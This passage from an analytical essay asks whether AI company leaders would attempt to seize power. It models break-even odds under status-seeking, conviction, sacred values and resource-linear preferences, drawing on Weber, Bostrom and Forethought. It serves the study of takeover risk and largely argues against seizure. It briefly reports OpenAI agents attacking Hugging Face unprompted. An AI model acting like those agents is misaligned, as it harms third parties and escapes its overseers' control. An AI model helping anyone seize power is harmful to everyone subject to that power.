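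The main difficulty is knowing whom a billionaire compares themselves with. Someone with $100 billion has almost no rank left to gain in the whole population, but could still be the least wealthy of five AI company leaders.

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) point out in their review, *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, that wealth brings no extra respect from someone equally wealthy, and that what earns respect differs from group to group. In one university research group, income was unrelated to status, and technical skill mattered most. AI company leaders may likewise compare the quality of their models, the researchers they attract or the attention they get from governments. If so, money could buy some of what brings status, such as computing power, but would not guarantee the highest status.

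Anderson and colleagues concluded in their review that the desire for status is a fundamental motive because it met their four conditions: it affects long-term wellbeing, drives many kinds of behaviour, exists independently of other motives and appears across cultures and personalities. In their earlier studies, people's status in their groups was fairly strongly associated with their wellbeing, and MBA students became happier or less happy as their status rose or fell after graduation.

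But the review covers the desire for respect and deliberately leaves out research on people who gain influence through fear. Anderson and colleagues write that few scholars, if any, think humans have a fundamental need for that kind of influence. The review is therefore good evidence that leaders are likely to care what others think of them, but much weaker evidence that they would want to rule people who despise them.

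### Rank taken by force and rank freely given

Psychologists and anthropologists distinguish two kinds of rank, dominance and prestige. Henrich and Gil-White set out the distinction in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). Dominance rests on force or the threat of it, whereas people give prestige freely. In their theory, prestige arose because humans learn by copying successful people. A learner who flatters and defers to a skilled hunter can spend more time near him and learn more of the skill.

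The head of an AI company has some coercive power, such as the ability to fire people, but much of the leader's standing depends on other people's choices. Researchers want to work there, customers pay for the product, and officials ask for advice. Seizing power would greatly increase the leader's dominance but could destroy much of their prestige, because people who can no longer refuse are not deferring voluntarily. The new ruler might still hear plenty of praise, but would have trouble telling which praise was sincere.

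In the main example, a leader with $100 billion and logarithmic utility was five tenfold increases in wealth above failure, and needed a 62.5% chance of success for a seizure to be worthwhile. Suppose the leader also values other people's respect as much as another five tenfold increases in wealth, and would lose all of that respect by failing. If succeeding also destroyed it, the leader would be worse off than before even after a successful seizure, so no chance of success would be high enough. If success preserved four-fifths of the respect, the leader would need an 83% chance.

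Rank won by force also tends to be less secure than rank won through respect. *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy* (Cheng, 2020) describes a four-month study of student project teams. Domineering members had a lot of influence at first but lost their advantage by the fourth week, while respected members gained influence over the course of the study. Cheng also reviews evidence that people form coalitions against bullies, as many other primates do, and that human coalitions are larger and more effective because people have language and weapons.

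Student teams are only loosely comparable to a dictatorship, because a student who is tired of a domineering teammate doesn't risk being shot. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, also argue that dominance still brings people influence in many societies, and that one person can have both kinds of rank. A respected leader attracts followers, who can then help coerce everyone else. A popular AI company leader might therefore keep the admiration of supporters while ruling opponents by force.

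Zeng and colleagues add that subordinates can restrain a dominant individual by withholding help or leaving the group. AI that replaced soldiers and officials would remove much of this leverage, so coalitions might threaten an AI-backed ruler less than they threatened earlier rulers. But AI would not make the people who lost admire the winner, and a leader who wants to be first may care most about their respect.

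Whether seizing power would improve a leader's standing also depends on what the leader wants to be first at. A leader who wants to have built the best AI would not achieve that by shutting down a rival's laboratory, because that would end the contest without showing who would have won.

### Rivals with a shared history

Several AI company leaders have known one another for years. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI before they became competitors, and Amodei worked there before he co-founded Anthropic.

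In their testimony, Musk and Altman gave reasons other than a wish to outrank rivals. Musk cited worries about safety, and Altman cited his objection to any one person being in control. Leaving a company to found a competitor doesn't show a wish for rank either, since people also do that for money, for independence or because they disagree about how to do the work.

A leader who wants to beat a rival and one who thinks the rival is dangerous will do many of the same things, such as recruiting the rival's staff, trying to build better systems sooner and warning officials about the other company. But if a competitor they trusted took the lead, a leader worried only about safety would be relieved, while one who wanted to be first would still be disappointed. Competitors in this industry seldom trust one another enough for outsiders to see this difference.

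A leader may not be able to tell the two motives apart either. Believing that a rival would misuse AI is more comfortable than admitting to wanting to win. Public quarrels could make this worse. Disrespect is a common cause of anger, and Anderson and colleagues cite research that people are especially likely to react violently to public insults. Nearly all such quarrels stop far short of a coup, but a leader who feels humiliated may overestimate how dangerous a rival is, and so how much there is to lose by waiting.

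### If today's ranking became permanent

A company that is behind a rival usually has time to catch up. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before Musk's SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX overtook it by a wide margin. Outstanding engineers are scarce and hard for outsiders to recognise, and many of them care about more than pay, so a newcomer with less money can beat an established rival by attracting better people.

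Some people argue that advanced AI could stop newcomers from overtaking established leaders. If AI systems could do almost any job better than people, anyone with enough money could run thousands of copies of the best AI engineer. Talent would no longer give a newcomer an advantage, and those who started with the most computers, factories and money would stay ahead, perhaps permanently.

If the ranking might become permanent, the leader in front would have more reason to be careful, while the leader in last place might take a desperate gamble. Suppose all five leaders have $100 billion and are ranked by the quality of their AI. Each has logarithmic utility and values each step up in rank as much as a tenfold increase in wealth. As before, success would make a leader first, with $100 trillion, and failure would leave the leader last, with $1 million. To break even, the leader in front would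 need a 75% chance of success, the one in the middle 58%, and the one in last place 42%. If permanence made rank ten times as important to them, the figures would be 94%, 52% and 10%.

That changes if the leader in front fears an attack. If there is a 50% chance that a rival would otherwise seize power and take everything, the 94% threshold falls to 47%. The leader could then have reason to attempt a seizure just to keep their lead.

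The argument for a permanent ranking depends on AI making almost all human skill economically unimportant and on governments leaving the resulting fortunes alone, though voters might tax them heavily or break up the companies. If every rich person could buy the same AI engineers, the ranking would favour the owners of capital in general, not necessarily the heads of AI companies. A leader who was already ahead could also lock in the lead lawfully by waiting, so permanence alone gives that leader no reason to break the law.

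People could also stop basing status on wealth. Different groups admire different things, and a society in which nobody could get ahead in business might come to admire athletes, musicians or good neighbours. Being the richest person for a thousand years would then bring little respect.

### What rivals do to one another

AI company leaders already have enough money to satisfy any wish to stand above the general public, but money can't guarantee them a place above equally rich rivals. A leader who wants respect would gain more from lawful success than from seizing power, because others would give that respect freely. Seizing power offers more to a leader who is falling behind, or who wants to make sure that nobody can ever catch up.

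The same rivalry makes a seizure harder to carry out. If one of five leaders took over, the other four would lose their standing, and perhaps their companies. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues that the pursuit of position often imposes large economic costs on others, as well as hurt feelings, and a seizure would be an extreme case. The other four would be better placed than most people to resist, because they have advanced AI systems, staff who can recognise suspicious behaviour, and access to governments. But they may not discover a secret plan inside a competitor's company until it is too late to stop it.

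Most of them should also prefer rules that stop anyone from taking over. Suppose the five leaders were equally likely to win a free-for-all and the four losers all counted as last. Each would have a one-in-five chance of scoring 1 and would otherwise score 0, for an average of 0.2. Under continued lawful competition, the average score is 0.5. The top three leaders would clearly do better to support limits on everyone, and even the fourth, with a score of 0.25, would do slightly better. The fifth already scores 0, so would need a reason other than rank to support the limits.

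## Conviction and the willingness to take risks

People who would not risk prison for money, control or first place may still risk it for a cause. An AI company leader might want to cure diseases, keep AI out of a dictator's hands or stop the technology from escaping human control. For such a leader, the gain from seizing power would be achieving that goal, which might seem worth losing a fortune for.

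A fortune can make this kind of commitment easier, although in the wealth argument it is only something to lose. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished people who live off politics, because they need the income, from people who live for it, because they enjoy having power or find meaning in serving a cause. He thought that only the wealthy could afford to live for politics without being paid. Similarly, a founder with $100 billion can spend every working hour on a cause without needing an income.

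### The calculation when the prize is a cause

In the earlier examples, the leader's cause succeeded only if they seized power. But a cure for cancer saves as many lives no matter who finds it, so a leader who really cares about the cause will also consider how it would fare if they obeyed the law. The cause succeeds with probability a if the leader doesn't try to seize power, s if they try and succeed, and f if they try and fail.

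In the main example, a leader with logarithmic utility had five tenfold increases in wealth to lose, out of eight between failure and success. If the leader values certain success for the cause as much as V more tenfold increases, the break-even probability is

p* = (5 + V(a − f)) / (8 + V(s − f))

Suppose the leader puts s at 90% and f at only 20%, because a failed coup would discredit the cause too.

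| Cause's chance if the leader obeys the law (a) | p* if the cause is worth nothing to the leader | p* if V = 10 | p* if V = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62.5% | 73% | 83% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 53% | 45% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 37% | 13% |

Stronger conviction makes a leader more cautious when the cause is doing well and more reckless when it seems to be failing. As conviction grows, the fortune matters less. In the middle row, where V is 100, the fortune accounts for only five of the 35 steps the leader stands to lose.

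Even a successful seizure might damage the cause. If the leader wanted AI to develop under democratic control, for example, seizing power could leave that cause worse off than not trying. Someone who cared only about the cause would then refuse to seize power even if success were certain.

All three chances are the leader's own guesses. People devoted to a cause may underestimate how well it would do without them and overestimate what they would achieve in power, and both mistakes lower the threshold.

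### Weber's two ethics

The table assumes that a leader judges actions by their results, but not everyone with a cause does. Weber distinguished an ethic of conviction (an "ethic of ultimate ends" in the standard English translation) from an ethic of responsibility. People who follow an ethic of conviction do what they believe is right and leave the results to God, while those who follow an ethic of responsibility hold themselves answerable for the results they could have foreseen. Weber said that a committed revolutionary who follows an ethic of conviction would be unmoved even by proof that his action would set his own class back.

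Weber thought that the ethic of conviction, followed consistently, would rule out every morally dangerous means, including violence. But its followers seldom stayed consistent. People who had just been preaching love against violence would call for one last violent act to bring about a world without violence. A leader who seized power to make sure that nobody could ever seize it again would be making the same argument.

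The ethic of responsibility doesn't rule out a seizure either. Weber wrote that a politician has to resist evil by force, "or else you are responsible for the evil winning out." Someone who thought a rival was about to become a dictator could use that sentence to justify striking first. But the same ethic requires them to answer for everything else the seizure would foreseeably cause. Weber emphasised that revolutionaries tend to overlook the consequences of needing followers. Followers expect rewards such as revenge, power and loot, so what a revolution achieves depends more on their motives than on the leader's. An AI workforce would not want loot, though its loyalty would be hard to check.

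Weber thought no ethical theory could settle when a good end justifies a dangerous means. He also guessed that nine out of ten people who claimed to act from pure conviction were "windbags" who did not realise what they were taking on.

### Values that people refuse to sell

According to the wealth argument, a leader compares everything by a single measure, so a large enough fortune can outweigh whatever seizing power offers. Psychologists use the term sacred values for commitments that people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested whether people become more willing to give up such a commitment when they are offered more money.

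They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Islamic Jihad. All participants opposed compromise on the issues in the study, but some also said no benefit to their people could ever justify it. These absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

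Each participant responded to one of three versions of an imaginary peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank in return for peace. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third added no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return. Under the basic deal, Israel would already take in no refugees, so this concession was only symbolic.

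As an economist would expect, the extra money made people who were not absolutists less opposed to the deal. But it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. It roughly halved the odds that students among them would express intense anger and disgust, although it did not make people more confident that the deal would work.

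Leaders in the conflict sometimes talked the same way. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman who said in 2006 that once Israel apologised for 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating the right of return. *Reframing Sacred Values* also draws on interviews with leaders, which researchers compared with survey answers from the people those leaders led. A value doesn't have to be religious to produce this reaction. In The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran lists Iran's right to nuclear capability among values that started with no religious content, so people can come to treat a technology as sacred too.

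These results do not easily apply to a founder considering a coup. The deals were hypothetical, so respondents lost nothing by rejecting them, and most of the money would have gone to a government rather than to them. Respondents were also refusing to give something up, whereas the founder would be committing a crime to get something. Laboratory experiments had already led some researchers to suspect that people give up "sacred" values when offered enough in return.

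If an AI company leader held a cause sacred, making the leader richer would not weaken the commitment, and offering money to drop it could backfire. But a leader who held elected government sacred would refuse to overthrow it, however large the prize. That would be better protection than a low marginal utility of money, because it would not depend on the odds of success. Nobody has tested which values, if any, AI company leaders hold sacred.

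### Leaders who came to power by revolution

Political scientists have looked for a link between conviction and risk in leaders who won power through revolution. These leaders are more likely than others to start international conflicts. In *The Foreign Policies of Revolutionary Leaders*, Van Orden (2019) uses four case studies to try to explain this through identity and emotion. On this account, some leaders take risks partly because of who they believe they are.

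Other explanations are possible. Colgan and Lucas (2017), in *Revolutionary Pathways*, separate the effects of the new leader from those of the revolution itself, which disrupts a country's established relationships. Revolutions also often produce personal dictatorships, in which nobody can punish the ruler for a reckless war. We could learn nothing from either explanation about the character of a founder who has never staged a revolution.

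A leader's appetite for risk is also hard to predict from their past. Military service, for example, might make people more willing to use force because they understand it, or less willing because they have seen what it does.

Studies of revolutionary rulers also leave out the revolutionaries who lost. Suppose 100 politicians hold equally strong convictions, ten of them try to seize power, and one succeeds. A study of rulers would include only that one, so strong conviction would appear to go with taking enormous risks, even though 90 politicians with equally strong convictions never tried.

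Vladimir Lenin, whose Bolshevik party seized power in Russia in November 1917, is one of the winners. The government had ordered his arrest in July, and he was in hiding when he began writing to his party's central committee to demand an armed uprising. He thought waiting would be fatal, partly because he expected the government to surrender the capital, Petrograd, to the German army. In October he returned to the city in disguise, and the committee voted ten to two in favor of the uprising. The two opponents, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, had worked closely with him for years. They argued that the party could expect to do well in the coming elections and should not stake everything on an uprising that might fail.

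All 12 people in the room wanted a socialist revolution, so conviction can't explain why they disagreed. They disagreed about how the cause would do if they waited, which is the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table. Lenin got his way, but the Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote in the elections, which went ahead after the seizure. They dissolved the elected assembly in January 1918 after one day, and millions died in the civil war.

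Weber was thinking of socialists like these when he discussed ends and means. Lenin had led the radical wing of the Zimmerwald movement, named after the Swiss village where antiwar socialists met in 1915. Weber said its revolutionaries preferred several more years of war followed by a revolution to immediate peace without one. They were willing to accept the terrible suffering of a longer war for what he called a "very modest result", since any properly trained socialist, he said, would have admitted that the revolution could not yet produce a socialist economy.

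Lenin had no fortune to protect, and the police were already looking for him. An AI company leader has far more to lose, so Lenin's decision to seize power is a poor guide to what a committed billionaire would do.

### If we do not build it, someone worse will

Several AI company leaders have said that one reason they build a technology they consider dangerous is that others would build it without them. Musk, for example, testified that he did not want companies like Google to be the only ones controlling AI. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In a January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he called the transition to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable".

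As an argument for founding a company, this has three premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. How well it goes depends on who builds it.
3. We would build it more responsibly than whoever would take our place.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that this kind of thinking led to Anthropic. He believed AI could be less risky overall with the company than without it, if it built carefully and gave competitors reasons to copy its safety practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

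If the company in front has the most influence, the argument also supports trying to stay ahead. Amodei agrees that his strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. But he denies that the strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that this draws its competitors into both races.

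In principle, someone could use the argument to justify seizing power. They would have to believe that a worse person was about to gain control, that no lawful action could prevent it, and that their own unchecked rule would be better. Amodei does not draw that conclusion. He writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and in his November essay he proposes laws to restrict companies like his own.

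Justifying a coup also requires a much more demanding comparison than justifying starting a company, where a founder has to be better than the next most likely founder. Leaders who believe they meet that standard can't infer from it that they would be better than an elected government restrained by courts and a free press, and by enough to outweigh the harm of the coup itself.

Anybody can use the argument about anybody else, so it is dangerous even when people make it sincerely. If five leaders each believe they are the most responsible of the five, at least four are wrong. When one speeds up to stay ahead, the others see a reckless competitor and have more reason to speed up themselves.

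### Amodei's call to slow down

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz read Amodei's January essay as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless. By September, Amodei was arguing that the industry had to slow down.

He still wanted AI to cure diseases and still worried about authoritarian governments. But he now thought that AI was improving much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet. He argued that another year or two of preparation could therefore greatly reduce the risk, whereas in 2023 companies would not have known what to do with the extra time.

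He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

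If these leaders mean what they wrote, conviction can embolden people but also restrain them, even while they compete. But there are less flattering explanations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown helps whoever is in front. Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time without companies giving up commercial advantage or the United States giving up its lead. Musk also had a commercial interest in Anthropic, which was a major customer for his data centres, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

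Actions that involve a sacrifice are better evidence of conviction than essays. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 staff from improving its models to safety and security, and introduced a trial 14-day wait before researchers could use a newly trained model to help develop the next one. These steps probably cost Anthropic money and reduced its lead, though a company growing that fast can withstand a six-week delay.

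The outside evaluators are more relevant to a possible seizure. Amodei wrote that they would have desks in Anthropic's offices and "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that they could also publish their findings independently, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Anyone planning to misuse the company's AI in secret would have a strong reason to keep such people out. But the evaluators' job is to check safety practices, and they might not notice a plot involving only a few senior people.

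Governments were less enthusiastic about the slowdown. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected it and that China's leadership called it a "Cold War playbook". A leader who thought disaster was near might take this as proof that lawful persuasion had failed. Amodei responded in November by proposing legislation and introducing delays at his own company. He still thought halting AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build it first. He could therefore become less willing to slow down if he thought those states were catching up.

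### Whether a cause needs a seizure

A rich leader can legally do a great deal for a cause by funding research, campaigns or even a whole AI company. But money can't buy success that depends on other people's choices. Anthropic, for example, can delay its own models, but it can't pay China or a well-funded competitor to wait.

A government can compel every company in its territory to slow down, which a company leader cannot do. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult without government support. But a leader can ask legislators to use the state's power, so seizing it would be worthwhile only if they refused and time was short. Even then, the leader would control only one country. Amodei's "someone worse" is an authoritarian state, and a coup in Washington would not remove the government in Beijing. The coup might also leave the United States too divided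 to compete or negotiate.

Leaders devoted to a cause have a reason not to seize power that leaders who care only about money lack, because they would be risking the cause as well as themselves. If the leader of a company known for AI safety attempted a coup, governments and the public might distrust anyone who talked about AI safety afterwards. Weber warned that people who pursue an ultimate good by force, without regard for the consequences, can leave their goals "damaged and discredited for generations".

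## Wanting to decide humanity's long-term future

A leader might want something that can be finished, such as curing cancer, but might also want something with no end point, such as a future with as many happy people in it as possible. In that case, Premise 2, that each further dollar is worth less than the last, would fail even for the richest person alive.

Such a leader has a resource-linear preference, under which twice the resources are twice as good, however much one already has. This corresponds to a curvature of 0 in the utility formula. Other goals can be met completely with a modest share of resources. Someone who wants humanity to survive, or every child to have enough to eat, would gain little from having the resources of two galaxies instead of one.

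### How small $100 billion is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), estimated how many people the future could hold. He calculated that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10^13 stars, and supposed that ten billion people could live around an average star. That makes 10^23 people, more than ten trillion times as many as are alive now. He considered this conservative because computers might support far more minds than could live on planets.

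In the main example, $100 billion was a thousandth of the prize. Suppose it buys a thousandth of what people could do with one star:

10^10 people × 1/1,000 = 10^7 people

10^7 people ÷ 10^23 people = 10^−16

This leader's whole fortune gets them 10^−16 of the way to the goal. If seizing power brought control of everything, and the leader cared only about what they themselves controlled, an attempt would break even at a 10^−16 chance of success.

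No real coup offers that prize, because a new ruler would have to hold on to power against everyone else on Earth and could not reach the stars without much better technology. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) expect that AI far beyond human abilities would make these resources reachable with self-replicating spacecraft, but they assume such AI for the sake of analysis and don't argue that it is coming. Still, if a successful coup had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the stars, the threshold would rise only to 10^−10.

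The same numbers are reassuring for easily satisfied goals. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that there is "plenty to go around" even if humanity wastes some of what it could reach. *Superintelligence 25*, a discussion of the book on the forum LessWrong, points out that this is true under only some plausible values.

Resource-linear preferences can also be selfish. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the examples of wanting 2,000 identical blissful copies of oneself twice as much as 1,000, or wanting galaxies as collector's items. Bostrom observed in 2003 that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than many people of more modest means. Premise 2 is about what money can buy today, but Bostrom thought advanced technology might provide new ways to turn resources into wellbeing.

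### Whether a good future is a narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that most of the likely futures probably aren't nearly as good as possible. If they were, a leader could care about the whole future and still be content to leave it to others. The paper describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise. This is close to the best humanity could do on moral views the paper calls easygoing, but it misses most of what was possible on views the paper calls fussy.

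On resource-linear views, a future has to be vast to come close to the best possible one. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society filling only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best possible future. How people use the resources also matters greatly on these views, because the best uses are probably far better than almost all others. A civilisation could fill the universe with happy people and still lose most of the value by misunderstanding what makes a life good, or by treating digital minds badly.

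A person who thinks value has an upper limit may be in the same position. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, then humanity can change the total only slightly. Diminishing returns hardly matter over such a small range, as with Bernoulli's small bets.

Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that linear views can seem fanatical. Anyone who holds one should prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction to a guarantee of the common-sense utopia. Most people would presumably choose the utopia. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren or hollow. But to someone who accepts a linear view, it matters enormously who decides how humanity uses its resources, and they may conclude that they should decide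 themselves.

### What leaders have said they want

Jenkins (2017) reports in *How Elon Musk Plans to Create a ‘Self-Sustaining City’ on Mars* that Musk says, in a paper published in the journal *New Space*, that humanity will go extinct unless it colonises another planet.

The same city came up in the 2017 negotiations over OpenAI. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Elon Musk sought $80B for Mars colonization, OpenAI president says in trial*, Brockman testified that Musk argued he deserved a majority stake because of his business experience, and "said he needed $80 billion to create a city" on Mars. OpenAI had made the same claim in January 2026 in *The truth Elon left out*, a post attacking Musk's lawsuit.

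Both accounts come from Musk's opponents in court. Brockman's private notes from November 2017, which OpenAI quotes in the post, are somewhat better evidence because he wrote them long before the lawsuit, though OpenAI chose which notes to publish. After a conversation with Zilis, he wrote that Musk was "not going to give up on mars". Musk testified that he was worried about AI safety and expected his majority stake to shrink.

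If the claim about Mars is accurate, Musk wanted money for something other than personal spending, and the usual estimates of γ would not apply to it. When a project has a fixed price, the last billion can matter more than the first. Even so, this goal is not resource-linear, because Musk could now pay $80 billion himself and a second city would presumably add less protection against extinction than the first. A self-sustaining city might cost many times more than $80 billion, but that would be a reason to get richer, and would be a reason to seize power only if a government blocked the project.

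The other leaders' stated goals also look easy to satisfy by this standard, since people could achieve all of them without leaving the solar system. Amodei wants AI to cure diseases and to stay out of authoritarian hands, and OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

Forethought considers cosmic-scale values very unusual today. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return, so few of them seem to have run out of other uses for money. But some may be investing now to give more later, and a weak resource-linear preference could go unnoticed in anyone who isn't extremely rich. Suppose a person would spend their first $1 billion on themselves and put every dollar after that towards a resource-linear goal. With $10 million they would look entirely self-interested, but with $100 billion they would devote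 99% of it to the goal. They would then accept very long odds, like the leader with a γ of 0 in the main example.

If a leader wants to decide humanity's long-term future, being rich strengthens their motive to seize power, which is the opposite of what the wealth argument assumes. Once they have satisfied the wants that money can satisfy, they put any further money toward the wants that remain.

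### A good future and one's own rule over it

According to Brockman, as reported in *Mars Ambitions and Power Struggles*, Musk also insisted that he alone would decide when to give up control. OpenAI says Musk told them he had suffered from not having full control in the past. Wanting a city on Mars and wanting to run OpenAI are separate motives, but someone who trusts no one else to finish a project will demand control for the project's sake. So even if Brockman remembered the demand correctly, it doesn't show which of the two Musk wanted more.

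The two wishes have very different implications for a seizure. When a cause matters so much that the leader's own fortune hardly counts, the earlier formula for causes reduces to

p* = (a − f) / (s − f)

The leader expects the future to be some percentage as good as the best possible future. That percentage is a if they obey the law, s if they seize power, and f if they try to seize power and fail. The values in the table are invented.

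| What the leader believes | a | s | f | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others would do nearly as well as I would | 40% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Others will miss the target and I probably won't | 5% | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| All of us will probably miss it | 5% | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| Only a future that I rule is worth anything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In this formula, only the damage a failed attempt would do to the future deters these leaders. The risk of prison is not included. If they expected no damage, f would equal a, and any chance of success would be enough to motivate a leader who expected to rule better than others would.

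Bostrom's reasoning suggests they should worry a great deal about the damage. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he calculated that cutting the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A leader who agreed should be very reluctant to increase that risk even slightly by starting a fight over advanced AI. But the same priority could tempt a leader to seize power if they thought everyone else was being reckless. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn mention that, if uncoordinated technology became dangerous enough, it might be better to let some actor gain a decisive advantage and use it to stabilise the world. That actor could be an elected government, but a company leader might think it should be them.

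### Whether to trust one's own judgement

MacAskill guesses that, if humanity survives, the future will on average be worth 5% to 10% of what it could be. A leader who accepted the 5% figure would be in the second row of the table only if they expected a future under their own rule to be worth ten times as much. But the reasons for thinking humanity would miss a narrow target also apply to a single ruler, and a leader who took them seriously would be in the third row.

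Forethought considers whether people who accept the narrow-target view should therefore seek power. The answer depends largely on whether people who reflected under good conditions would come to agree about what is good and act on it. A surprising number of readers of earlier drafts thought that even a world dictator would probably work out what is good and act on it. If they were right, it would hardly matter who ruled, and a leader would have no reason to take power from anyone else.

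If people would never agree, anyone else's ideal future would look nearly worthless to the leader, which would strengthen the case for taking power. Forethought replies that most people can't gain enough power for it to matter. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would raise the value of the future, by their own standards, by about one part in a million. They could probably do more good by acting as if agreement were possible and helping humanity survive or choose well.

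That is a good reply to almost everyone, but it doesn't apply to people who can enormously multiply their power, such as an AI company leader who could take over the world. A better reply to that leader is that when only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the right values. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) similarly warns that insisting our own norms must prevail at all costs may be "objectionable and unwise".

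Neither point will persuade a leader who thinks there are no right values to find. But a leader who wants their own values to win whether or not they are right has stopped trying to find out what would be best, and that motive is hard to distinguish from wanting to rule. MacAskill responds to the possibility that people would never agree by caring less about what happens on a cosmic scale. He thinks his considered preferences would then be closer to common sense.

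### Sharing the future lawfully

A leader with an easily satisfied goal could achieve nearly all of it with a small lawful share of the stars, since even one ten-thousandth of the Virgo Supercluster is a billion stars. Forethought describes a bargain in which people with common-sense values keep the Milky Way and people who want the largest possible happy population take the other galaxies, so each group gets almost everything it wants.

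Bargaining is harder among people who each want as many resources as possible for different purposes. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* treats logarithmic utility as often the better assumption for large quantities of resources, but that assumption would not fit these people. Suppose five leaders can either divide the $100 trillion prize equally or fight for all of it, and losing leaves a leader with $1 million. A leader with logarithmic utility would need a 91% chance of winning to turn down a guaranteed fifth, while one who values every dollar equally would need only 20%.

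If the five are equally strong, each has that one-in-five chance of winning. Any damage from the fight then makes the deal the better option for all of them, even those with resource-linear preferences. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) argues more generally that agents with different values can expect to do better by compromising than by continuing to fight for everything.

They may also gain by jointly paying for things they all value. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, everyone would by default spend all their resources on simulations of themselves. They could instead agree to make something that each of them values a thousand times less. Because everyone contributes, each gets a million times as much of it and is a thousand times better off.

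These bargains are least reliable when one party is far ahead. A leader who values every additional unit of resources equally and has a 60% chance of winning would accept a bargain only if it gave them at least 60% of everything, and the other four may not believe the leader's odds are that good.

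## Living much longer

Someone who has bought everything they want still has only a few decades to enjoy it. Advanced AI might speed up medical research, so an AI company leader could hope to live decades longer, or even centuries. In the wealth argument, rich people avoid risks because each extra dollar matters less to them, but this also makes time more valuable to them.

### What a year of life is worth

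*The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) shows how this works. In its basic model, a person who expects to live x more years and consumes c in each has a lifetime utility of x × u(c), and being dead has a utility of 0.

In most economic problems, adding a constant to utility changes nobody's decisions. Here it matters, because it raises the value of being alive compared with being dead. The usual formula gives negative numbers when γ is above 1, which would make every life worse than death, so Hall and Jones add a positive constant b:

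u(c) = b + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

One more year of life adds u(c), and one more dollar of consumption adds c^(−γ). Dividing the first by the second gives the value of a year in dollars. Dividing again by c gives its value in years' worth of consumption:

value of a year = b × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1)

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption of about $40,000. If we count average consumption as 1 and set γ to 2, then 6 = b − 1, so b is 7. For someone who consumes $4 million a year, 100 times the average, a year of life is worth 7 × 100 − 1 = 699 times annual consumption, or about $2.8 billion.

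The formula gives a price for very small changes. Nobody could actually pay 699 years' worth of consumption for a whole extra year. To live 1% longer, the average person would give up about 6% of their spending every year, whatever the value of γ. The table shows the share that someone who consumes 100 times as much would give up.

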